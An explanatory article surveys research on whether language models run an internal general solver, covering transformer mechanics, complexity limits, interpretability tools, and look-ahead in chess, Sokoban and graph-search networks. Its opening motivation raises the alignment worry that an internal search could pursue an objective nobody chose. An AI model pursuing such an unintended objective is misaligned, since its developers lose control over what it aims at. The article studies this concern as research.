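# Do large language models run a general-purpose search or constraint solver internally?

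## What would count as a general solver inside a language model

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, can fit meetings into a calendar, finish a logic puzzle or find a route through a maze, though nobody programmed a method for any of these tasks into them. One explanation is that training has produced a general solver, meaning a single internal procedure that takes the problem or goal as an input and is reused across unrelated families of problems. The other is that the model has a very large collection of memorised answers, rules of thumb and methods that each work for one kind of problem. Both could give the same answers on most tests, so scores alone can't show which explanation is right, and researchers study the computation that produces the answers.

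Interest in the question comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A system that searches internally for whatever scores well on some objective could have an objective nobody chose. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, says that many alignment researchers rank this among their biggest concerns, but that it is unclear what "search" inside a network means.

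### From text to the next token

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers that each perform two operations.

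Attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three different matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward operation then processes each position separately. In its simplest version, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix.

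Both operations add their output to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calls this running total the residual stream. Later layers can read intermediate results that earlier layers added to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A forward pass is a single run from input to next token, through a fixed number of layers. The activations are the numbers computed during that pass, and the weights are the matrices, which are set in training and stay fixed in use.

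Within a pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 10 can never use a result from layer 20. The model can get around this by writing the result down, because the software appends each new token to the text and runs the network again with that token entering at the first layer. A chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer, therefore adds serial computation. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run through about 80,000 layers in sequence before it answers, but each pass can send only one token back to the first layer.

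### Search and constraint satisfaction

Search means finding a solution by generating partial or whole candidates, checking them against a goal, and continuing from the promising ones. A standard example is depth-first search, which *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) defines for a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. The procedure moves from the current node to an unvisited neighbour and marks it as visited. When no unvisited neighbour remains, the procedure goes back to the previous node and tries another branch. It stops when it reaches the target or runs out of branches.

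A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables, the values each may take, and rules on which combinations are allowed. For example, the variables could be three meetings (budget, hiring and design) and the values three time slots (nine, ten and eleven o'clock). The rules could be that no two meetings share a slot and that the budget meeting comes in the slot immediately before the hiring meeting. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign slots to meetings, and a brute-force program would write out and check each one.

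A constraint solver begins with propagation, which uses a constraint to rule out values without guessing. Budget cannot be at eleven, because no slot follows it, and hiring cannot be at nine, because no slot precedes it. That leaves two values for budget, two for hiring and three for design, or 12 combinations. Neither rule alone removes any more values, so the solver has to branch, which means picking a variable and guessing its value. Suppose it puts design at ten. The first rule then forces budget to nine and hiring to eleven, which breaks the second rule, because ten lies between them. The solver backtracks, undoing the guess that led to the contradiction and trying another. With design at nine, budget must be at ten and hiring at eleven, and both rules hold. (Design at eleven would also have worked.) The solver tried two timetables instead of 27. Sudoku has the same form, with 81 cells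 as the variables and the digits one to nine as the values.

*Searching for Search* offers a way to measure this. A process that narrows 2^N candidates down to one solution performs N bits of optimisation, and we can ask which steps supplied those bits. Narrowing 27 timetables to one takes about 4.8 bits, and propagation supplied a little over one of them before the solver made any guess. In larger problems, propagation or a better description of the problem can supply most of the bits. The essay's example is chess masters, who remember a board as a few familiar groups of pieces and so exclude most arrangements from the start. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

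### Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, defines general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process only has to handle a wide range of problems in some realistic environment. Solving every problem with a short description would mean solving NP-hard problems, for which nobody has a fast method.

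The process is therefore retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when only the goal given to it is changed. A route-finder that accepts any start and end point is retargetable, unlike a list of directions to the airport. Retargetability also lets the process call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with new end points.

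Wentworth wrote the post to show that search doesn't require "babble and prune", which means repeatedly generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Many people pictured search that way, and it would seem to take so much computation that they could easily conclude no trained network would contain it. Wentworth's counterexample is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Time is scarce, so the person first looks for a free slot in the calendar. Shops are everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait. Frozen food has to get home, so the slot should be at the end of the day if possible. Each thought rules out many possible plans, and the person has a full plan only at the end.

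Heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, make this efficient. Good heuristics tend to be specific to a subject, so it is unclear how a general process could have them. Wentworth's answer is that there are general ways of producing them, the best understood of which is problem relaxation. One ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls turns the shortest path into a straight line, and the searcher can use the length of that line to decide which corridors to try first. In the timetable above, one could set aside the design meeting and place only budget and hiring. They fit at nine and ten or at ten and eleven, and either choice leaves exactly one slot for design, so the searcher never makes the wrong guess.

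Heuristics of this kind depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For someone short of time, choosing a time slot first helps as much with a dentist's appointment as with groceries. Wentworth also allows a general solver to store solutions to recurring subproblems. A general solver may therefore contain a lot of memory and many rules of thumb, so finding either in a network does not show that the network lacks a general solver.

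Some readers pushed back in the comments under the post. Leon Lang asked whether the babbling had just moved out of sight, since a computer that lists the open shops must still go through a database of shops. Wentworth replied that generating candidates is fine for a small subproblem and fails for a large one, and that most of the work lies in breaking the large one up. Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition lets in too much. Inverting a matrix to fit a line to data takes in a problem and returns the best answer, yet it never weighs one proposal against another, and Sourbut would keep the word "search" for processes that do. The example is a good one, but breadth takes care of it: matrix inversion serves one family of problems. The objection does show why "general solver" is a safer term than "general search" for what a network might contain, since a network could work through constraints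 without ever comparing candidates. (Wentworth also argues that training favours such processes, which is a separate claim from the definition.)

### A ladder from memory to general solving

One can rank the cases between plain recall and a general solver in four levels. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models reason in several steps, provides examples of the lower three.

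The least general way for a model to answer a question is to recall a memorised answer. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands could work out France and then Paris, or it could have a direct link from the tower to Paris. Pan and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues (2024) found "shortcut neurons" that encode direct links from the first item in a chain to the last. Without such shortcuts, model performance on chained questions dropped by nearly a factor of three.

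A heuristic works on many inputs without computing the solution. Lin and colleagues (2025), in the same survey, studied arithmetic that models do without written steps and found that the models often treated operations as if their order made no difference. This gave right answers on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

A narrow solver computes solutions, but only for one family of problems. One that finds paths in trees, for example, can't work out a timetable. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find such paths and found a recognisable algorithm inside it. Attention heads start at the goal and climb the tree one level per layer, while other positions in the text serve as working memory for parts of the path.

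The highest level is a general solver. For example, one set of components in a language model would find the path when the prompt contains a tree, fill in the grid when it contains a Sudoku, and assign time slots when it contains three meetings. The model would also produce a different solution when only the goal in the prompt changes.

A single model can operate at several levels at once, using stored answers for famous puzzles and something better for unfamiliar ones. The top two levels are the hardest to distinguish, because a large collection of narrow solvers, with some mechanism that picks the right one, would pass almost any behavioural test that a general solver passes. Telling them apart requires examining the network's internals to see whether it uses the same machinery in each case.

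### Search on the page and search inside a pass

When a model writes "try design at ten; that breaks the second rule; try nine", it is searching, but much of the search takes place in the text. The text stores the guesses and failures, and each forward pass adds one small step. Ma and Sojoudi prove that even a two-layer transformer can perform exact depth-first search on a graph by writing one node at a time, because the written trace contains the list of nodes already visited.

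Other methods put even more of the search outside the network. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lists chain of thought as a search method alongside best-of-N (produce many answers and keep the best), beam search (extend several partial answers side by side) and Monte Carlo tree search (grow a tree of possible continuations). In the last three, an ordinary program decides what to keep. Good results from any of these methods are weak evidence for a solver in the weights and activations. Stronger evidence comes from what Pan and colleagues call implicit reasoning, where the model reaches the answer without writing the steps. Written search is still relevant, because the weights determine every move in it. A model that made good moves across unrelated kinds of problem would have some general ability, though perhaps only for selecting what to try next.

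### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and a hard question gets no more of them than an easy one. This limits how many steps in one pass can build on earlier ones. Theorists describe the limit by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve if their gates may take majority votes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes it as extremely parallel computation. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, as theorists widely conjecture, no such transformer can evaluate every Boolean formula or decide for every graph whether two nodes are connected.

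That conjecture remains unproved, and known results fall far short of it. The problem list *ACC0 Circuit Lower Bounds, Circuit-Analysis Algorithms* lists as open even the question of whether TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, a vastly larger class. AI systems have since settled several famous problems in this area, but no heading in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results from an internal OpenAI model as of October 7, 2026, reports a solution to this one.

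*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on any conjecture, a limit on function composition, in which a model looks up an item in one table, looks up the result in a second table, and so on. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states the limit, a transformer with L layers fails at L such lookups in sequence whenever H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is their dimension, p is the bits of precision and n is the length of the input. Because the exponent is so small, the theorem guarantees failure for a two-layer model with H × d × p equal to 65,536 only when the input has at least 2^4096 tokens. The theorem proves that a serial bottleneck exists, but it has no direct bearing on prompts of ordinary length.

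Parallel work can also shorten many problems that look serial. Suppose one stage of the network records, for every node in a graph, which nodes are one step away. The next stage can join pairs of these records to find the nodes two steps away, and the distance doubles with each further stage. Merrill and Sabharwal use this kind of doubling to prove that the number of layers needed for graph connectivity grows only with the logarithm of the input size. By their calculation, 32 layers suffice for graphs of up to 128 nodes and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion, or two more layers each time the number of nodes doubles. Ma and Sojoudi have a similar result for look-ahead, which means computing later steps in order to choose the present one. They show that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least three, can check 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is five steps for five layers and 129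 for ten.

These proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training succeeds covers only their two-layer model with carefully chosen data, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) includes the condition "But Only with the Right Data" in its subtitle. Some problems also can't be shortened as much. In constraint problems, each value ruled out may rule out the next, and a long chain of these eliminations may need nearly as many serial steps as it has links.

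*Searching for Search* describes another obstacle. A layer cannot feed its result back to itself, so if a search needs a subroutine five times in succession, the network must contain five copies of it, and training has to produce each one separately. An ordinary transformer could therefore reuse one solver across problems much more easily than it could loop that solver within a single pass. Chain of thought removes this obstacle if it is long enough. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T. But *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model can still compute only what constant-depth circuits can.

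### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a network computes. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For example, researchers might run a model on thousands of scheduling prompts, record the activations at layer 20, and train a probe to predict from them whether ten o'clock is still open for the design meeting. If the probe does well on new prompts, the information is present at that layer in a readable form, though the model may not use it. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero, and notes that they might have picked up something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. If a probe does poorly, the network may still hold the information in a format that this type of probe cannot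 read.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The experimenter removes or overwrites the component, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model gets timetables wrong but keeps its grammar and general knowledge, the component contributes something that timetables need. But ablation can also disrupt other parts of the network by giving them abnormal input, and a spare component can cover the loss, so that an important component appears unused. Ablating a general solver should harm performance on timetables, mazes and Sudoku together, but so would ablating whatever part of the network processes the rules in the prompt, so this result alone would not identify a solver.

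In activation patching, the experimenter copies activations from one run into another to test whether they change the output. For example, two prompts could both fix the design meeting at nine, with one requiring budget immediately before hiring and the other requiring hiring immediately before budget. The experimenter runs both, then reruns the first with a chosen set of activations copied in from the second. If the answer switches to hiring at ten and budget at eleven, those activations carry the rule, or something computed from it. Biran and colleagues (2024), whose work Pan and colleagues survey, used a variant on two-step factual questions. They copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one, which corrected some wrong answers, apparently because the model had completed the first step too late for the remaining layers to complete the second.

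Patching gives the most direct evidence of cause, but it doesn't show which procedure the model uses. The same patch would switch the output of both a solver and a table of stored answers indexed by rule. Telling them apart requires goals and combinations of rules that the training data cannot have covered, and a prediction of the intermediate results a solver would have to produce. The experimenter still has to guess what those results look like. A network that searched over constraints, like Wentworth's shopper, might never represent a candidate plan, so an experiment designed to find candidate plans would miss it.

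## Chess and Sokoban networks: look-ahead in systems trained on one game

Look-ahead is easier to test for in board games. A network that plans in chess has to represent later moves in some form, each move involves particular squares, and chess databases supply the best line of play for comparison. Some of the most detailed evidence of look-ahead therefore comes from networks that play a single game and process no text. Studying these networks can show whether training ever produces look-ahead without a hand-coded search procedure, though not what a language model contains.

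### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external Monte Carlo tree search. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses to decide which moves to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the tree search. With one forward pass per move, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

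The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and each token can use information from every other. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. This suggested that earlier layers might also store information about future moves at the squares where those moves land.

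Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so the team selected hard ones. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They dropped every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and every puzzle that Leela failed, which left 22,500. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the third move is the solver's next turn after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook on h4 while still choosing the knight move.

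For activation patching, the team made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that shifted Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network, because a rule of thumb would probably miss such a change. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Unsurprisingly, the landing square of the first move and the altered square also matter. Among the other 61 squares, patching the most damaging one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

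Attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, carry the information across the board. When the team patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 called L12H12 had by far the largest effect on average. It often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the single attention weight that links those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%, for example. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

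The team also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the rook heads could pass on information about what a rook on h4 would attack. When the team blocked the relevant piece's heads from getting information from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe identified that square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

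The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence, but their effects depend partly on which puzzles were selected. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares lines, as a search would.

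### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square changed the odds of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Probes predicted the seventh move's square poorly, but better than they did in a random network.

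L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. It responded most to one pattern, in which two moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, whether the pattern came early or late in the line. Using one component at several depths fits a procedure better than a list of memorised tactics. Other results suggest specialised parts. L12H12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in other positions. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

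Cruz tested whether the network compares lines by collecting 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. The later moves in both lines therefore seem to affect the choice of first move.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further signs of this in BT4, a newer Leela network. They split its computation into sparse features, components that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "opponent's knight". For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. The two lists overlapped by about 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move.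 The network appears to assess candidate moves side by side, using largely separate features, although some of this separation follows from the design, because each move's score comes from its own two squares. Search also has to continue from the promising candidates, and the overlap between features can't show whether the network does this.

### Correct solutions that the last layers override

A network may compute the right line but choose its move by some other process. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used a version of the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts a given layer's activations directly into move probabilities. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They called these "forgotten puzzles"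 and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

The look-ahead itself seems to work in these positions. When the team repeated the earlier experiments, patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, cutting the single attention weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the correct move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

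In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was a sacrifice or led to one, but the network usually played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers add a learned bias toward safe play. To test this, they added a vector to the layer 13 activations that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost.

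That is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes, but it may not be the whole explanation. With the same vector, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that it had failed at every layer, so there was no finished solution to uncover. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so a more aggressive network would solve some of them anyway. The late layers also improve play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the rating rose from about 1,100 at layer 10 to 2,268 for the full network.

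Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn from g2, where it had no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. The team traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defence.

These results make it risky to infer a network's behaviour from a mechanism found inside it. A researcher who finds a solver still has to measure how often its result decides the output, because other components also contribute. A low score on logic puzzles doesn't rule out an internal solver either, since a language model may have computed the solution and then overridden it.

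### Is Leela only imitating a tree search?

The developers trained this version of Leela on games that an earlier version had played with tree search. For each position, they trained the policy network to match the share of visits that the search had given each move. A sceptic can therefore object that Leela looks ahead because it learned to copy a program that looks ahead, and that the findings above are weak evidence about networks trained on anything else.

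The sceptic is right that this training signal was unusually helpful. It included a search's evaluation of every move in every position, which ordinary text almost never provides. But it covered only the immediate move, not the search tree or the later moves, so the network could not copy the search step by step and could have learned a large collection of tactical patterns instead. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the network looks ahead, but it does weaken the case for extending that finding to other kinds of training.

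Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move on average. Training on such positions would therefore have favored the correct move, so the network did not learn its preference for safety from the search's results there. Sandmann and colleagues also compare Leela with reasoning models, which are language models that developers train by sampling many chains of thought, checking the final answers and making the successful chains more likely. Like Leela, these models learn from the results of a search that they guided. The comparison makes Leela's training seem less unusual, but a reasoning model's search runs through written text, and training may improve the writing without moving any search into a single forward pass.

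### Sokoban agents trained without search targets

The objection does not apply to agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 with every step. No search program supplied better moves for it to copy, and the network had no built-in simulator of the game.

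The design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is recurrent, unlike a transformer. It runs the same three layers three times for each step of the game, carrying its activations forward from one run to the next and into the following step. The network, which has only 1.29 million parameters, can therefore keep working on one plan for as long as the level lasts.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. A second set predicted the agent's path. Across the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first formed a route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer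 one that worked.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to the activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases when they edited its own path, and in 56.2% to 80.6% when they edited the path of a box. With vectors from random probes, the rate never exceeded 34% on either test. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

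The plans improve when researchers give the network extra "thinking steps" by showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Bush and colleagues gave it five steps and found that the plan they could read from the activations became steadily more accurate. The network began to solve more levels with extra time at about the same point in training as the readable plans appeared. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps.

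The agent sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most of these circles come in the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six thinking steps removed about 75% of them. The plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Delay would not improve the output of a table of stored responses, so this behaviour supports the view that the network builds its plan by repeated computation.

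### How the Sokoban network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of the method and traces much of it in the weights. The network's activations form channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The team identified 59 channels that store parts of a path. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

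A route begins with activations next to a box or a target. Small grids of weights called kernels then extend it one square at a time, forward from the box or backward from the target, turning mainly when the way ahead is blocked. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the route, erasing the last few steps and letting another route grow. The team describes this as a form of backtracking. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. The network usually ends up with shorter routes because they connect box and target sooner. The team found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks it trained from different random starting points.

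Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They found no stored value for each plan, and the thinking time the network needed on a level didn't match the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed. The later paper also describes no separate scoring stage, but it shows partial routes that compete, shrinking when they hit an obstacle and growing when they don't. That fits the broader definition of search used here, which allows partial candidates.

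### Solvers with the rules in their weights

Leela and the Sokoban agent compute answers to positions that were not in their training data, so they are narrow solvers and not just stores of memorised answers. The Sokoban agent is retargetable within its game, since the walls, boxes and targets can be anywhere. Part of its method works beyond the 10 × 10 grids it trained on. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, but it failed on simple zigzag levels from 16 × 16 upwards, however much computing time it had. When the 2025 team made the route-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

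The rules of each game, however, are part of the network's machinery. The Sokoban kernels extend a route by one square because a push moves a box by one square. Leela's knight heads follow the knight's move, and its designers gave every square a code for the squares that some piece could reach from it. Neither network has an input for describing a different game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in Mini PacMan, but in an agent trained on that game, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A general solver would have to take the rules of chess or Sokoban as input and use the same machinery for both. Experiments on single-game networks cannot test whether a network can do this.

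## Finding paths in graphs: how many steps ahead a model can compute

Leela and the Sokoban agent each have the rules of one game in their weights. Path-finding in graphs is closer to general-purpose search, because each prompt gives the network a new list of links between nodes, with a new start and goal. Nearly all the networks in these experiments are transformers that read a sequence of tokens, and some are full language models. Researchers can also use the distance from start to goal as a simple measure of how many steps a model can compute before it writes anything.

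### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which only the first move is hard. A star graph has a start node in the centre and several branches of equal length leading away from it. The goal is the last node on one of the branches. In this example there are three branches of three nodes each, the start is 12 and the goal is 15:

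```
       4 --- 9 --- 2
      /
    12 --- 7 --- 1 --- 15
      \
       8 --- 3 --- 6
```

The model gets the graph as pairs of linked nodes in random order (3 6, 12 7, 9 2, 1 15, 12 4, 8 3, 7 1, 4 9, 12 8), not as a picture. The start and the goal follow the pairs, and the model has to find the node that comes after 12 on the way to 15.

The candidates are 4, 7 and 8, and nothing near the start distinguishes them. Each has one link to 12 and one link onwards, all the branches are equally long, and the numbers are random labels. A model that picks one at random is right a third of the time. To do better, it has to trace the links between the goal and the start. The goal, 15, appears in the pair "1 15", 1 appears in "7 1", and 7 has a link to 12. A model that follows only part of this chain still has to guess. The depth of the task is the number of nodes on a branch, and each extra node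 adds a link to trace.

### Tracing back from the goal

The tree-searching transformer, used earlier as an example of a narrow solver, has the learned method that is easiest to follow. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes this network, which has six layers and 1.2 million parameters and was trained on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. Given a tree's links, its root and a goal at the end of a branch, the network writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

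The network works backwards from the goal, a method the team calls backward chaining. This makes sense because a node in a tree can have several children but only one parent. In the first layer, attention copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, so the position of node 1 in the pair "7 1" also holds a 7. The same layer copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In the second layer, attention at the final position finds the pair whose child is the goal and copies the parent from it. The third layer does the same for that parent, and so on up the tree. On the star graph above, this method would retrieve node 1 in the second layer and node 7, the answer, in the third. Since the first layer only prepares the pairs, six layers can follow five links.

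Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the same node stood at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only the name of that node, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at text positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and later joins the pieces that overlap. Overwriting these positions with activations from another tree made no difference on paths of up to four links and very little on paths of five, but hurt performance substantially on longer ones. When neither method is enough, the network uses a heuristic and favors a child that has children of its own. So even this tiny network combines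 a solver with a heuristic, and a test that used only long paths could easily make it look as if it had only heuristics. The team studied only prompts that list the links in one particular order, and they warn that the results don't support the claim that transformers have general reasoning abilities.

### Path merging

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found six-layer transformers using a faster method than climbing one link per layer. They had trained the networks to name the next node on a path from start to goal. The graphs were directed, meaning that each link runs one way, and contained no loops.

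It relies on the same kind of doubling as Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, but here training found it. In every layer, the position of each node picks a node at the far end of its list of reachable nodes and adds that node's list to its own. Suppose the path runs through nodes 1 to 9 in order, which makes eight links:

| Stage | Node 1 reaches | Node 3 reaches | Node 5 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the links | 2 | 4 | 6 |
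| First merge | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 |
| Second merge | 2–5 | 4–7 | 6–9 |
| Third merge | 2–9 | 4–9 | 6–9 |

In the second merge, for example, node 1 already reaches node 3, so it adds node 3's list to its own and now reaches node 5. After the third merge, it reaches node 9. Extending the path one link at a time would have taken seven stages instead of three.

The network does this for all nodes at once, including those irrelevant to the question, rather than picking out promising routes and continuing from them. Path merging is therefore closer to propagation than to the trial and error of depth-first search.

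Saparov and colleagues checked the method on 2,000 graphs. For each graph, they altered attention weights and parts of the input to find which operations affected the answer, then reconstructed the chain of operations that led to it. Path merging accounted for almost all the examples in the trained network and did not appear in an untrained one. But the trained network often merged shorter lists than it could have. It had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double the distance with every merge.

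Ma and Sojoudi use the same doubling to derive a horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps for a transformer with k layers. The first layer prepares the pairs, and the second collects each node's direct neighbours. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered. The last layer checks whether the goal is within that distance of any neighbour of the current node, which adds one step. A six-layer transformer therefore has a horizon of nine steps, compared with the five links that Brinkmann's network can climb from the goal alone.

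The formula describes what the architecture allows under generous assumptions. Ma and Sojoudi set the weights by hand. They let every position read both earlier and later positions, which a normal language model can't do. The vectors must also grow in proportion to the number of nodes, because each has to hold a list of everything reachable. The look-ahead only helps with one move at a time in a written depth-first search. If the goal is out of range, the model moves to the next unvisited neighbour and goes back if that fails.

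### Why next-token training can miss the solution

Both methods fit in a small transformer, but Bachmann and Nagarajan found that training on star graphs produced neither. They trained several models to write out the full path, including a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. After training on as many as 200,000 graphs, the models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as choosing a branch at random.

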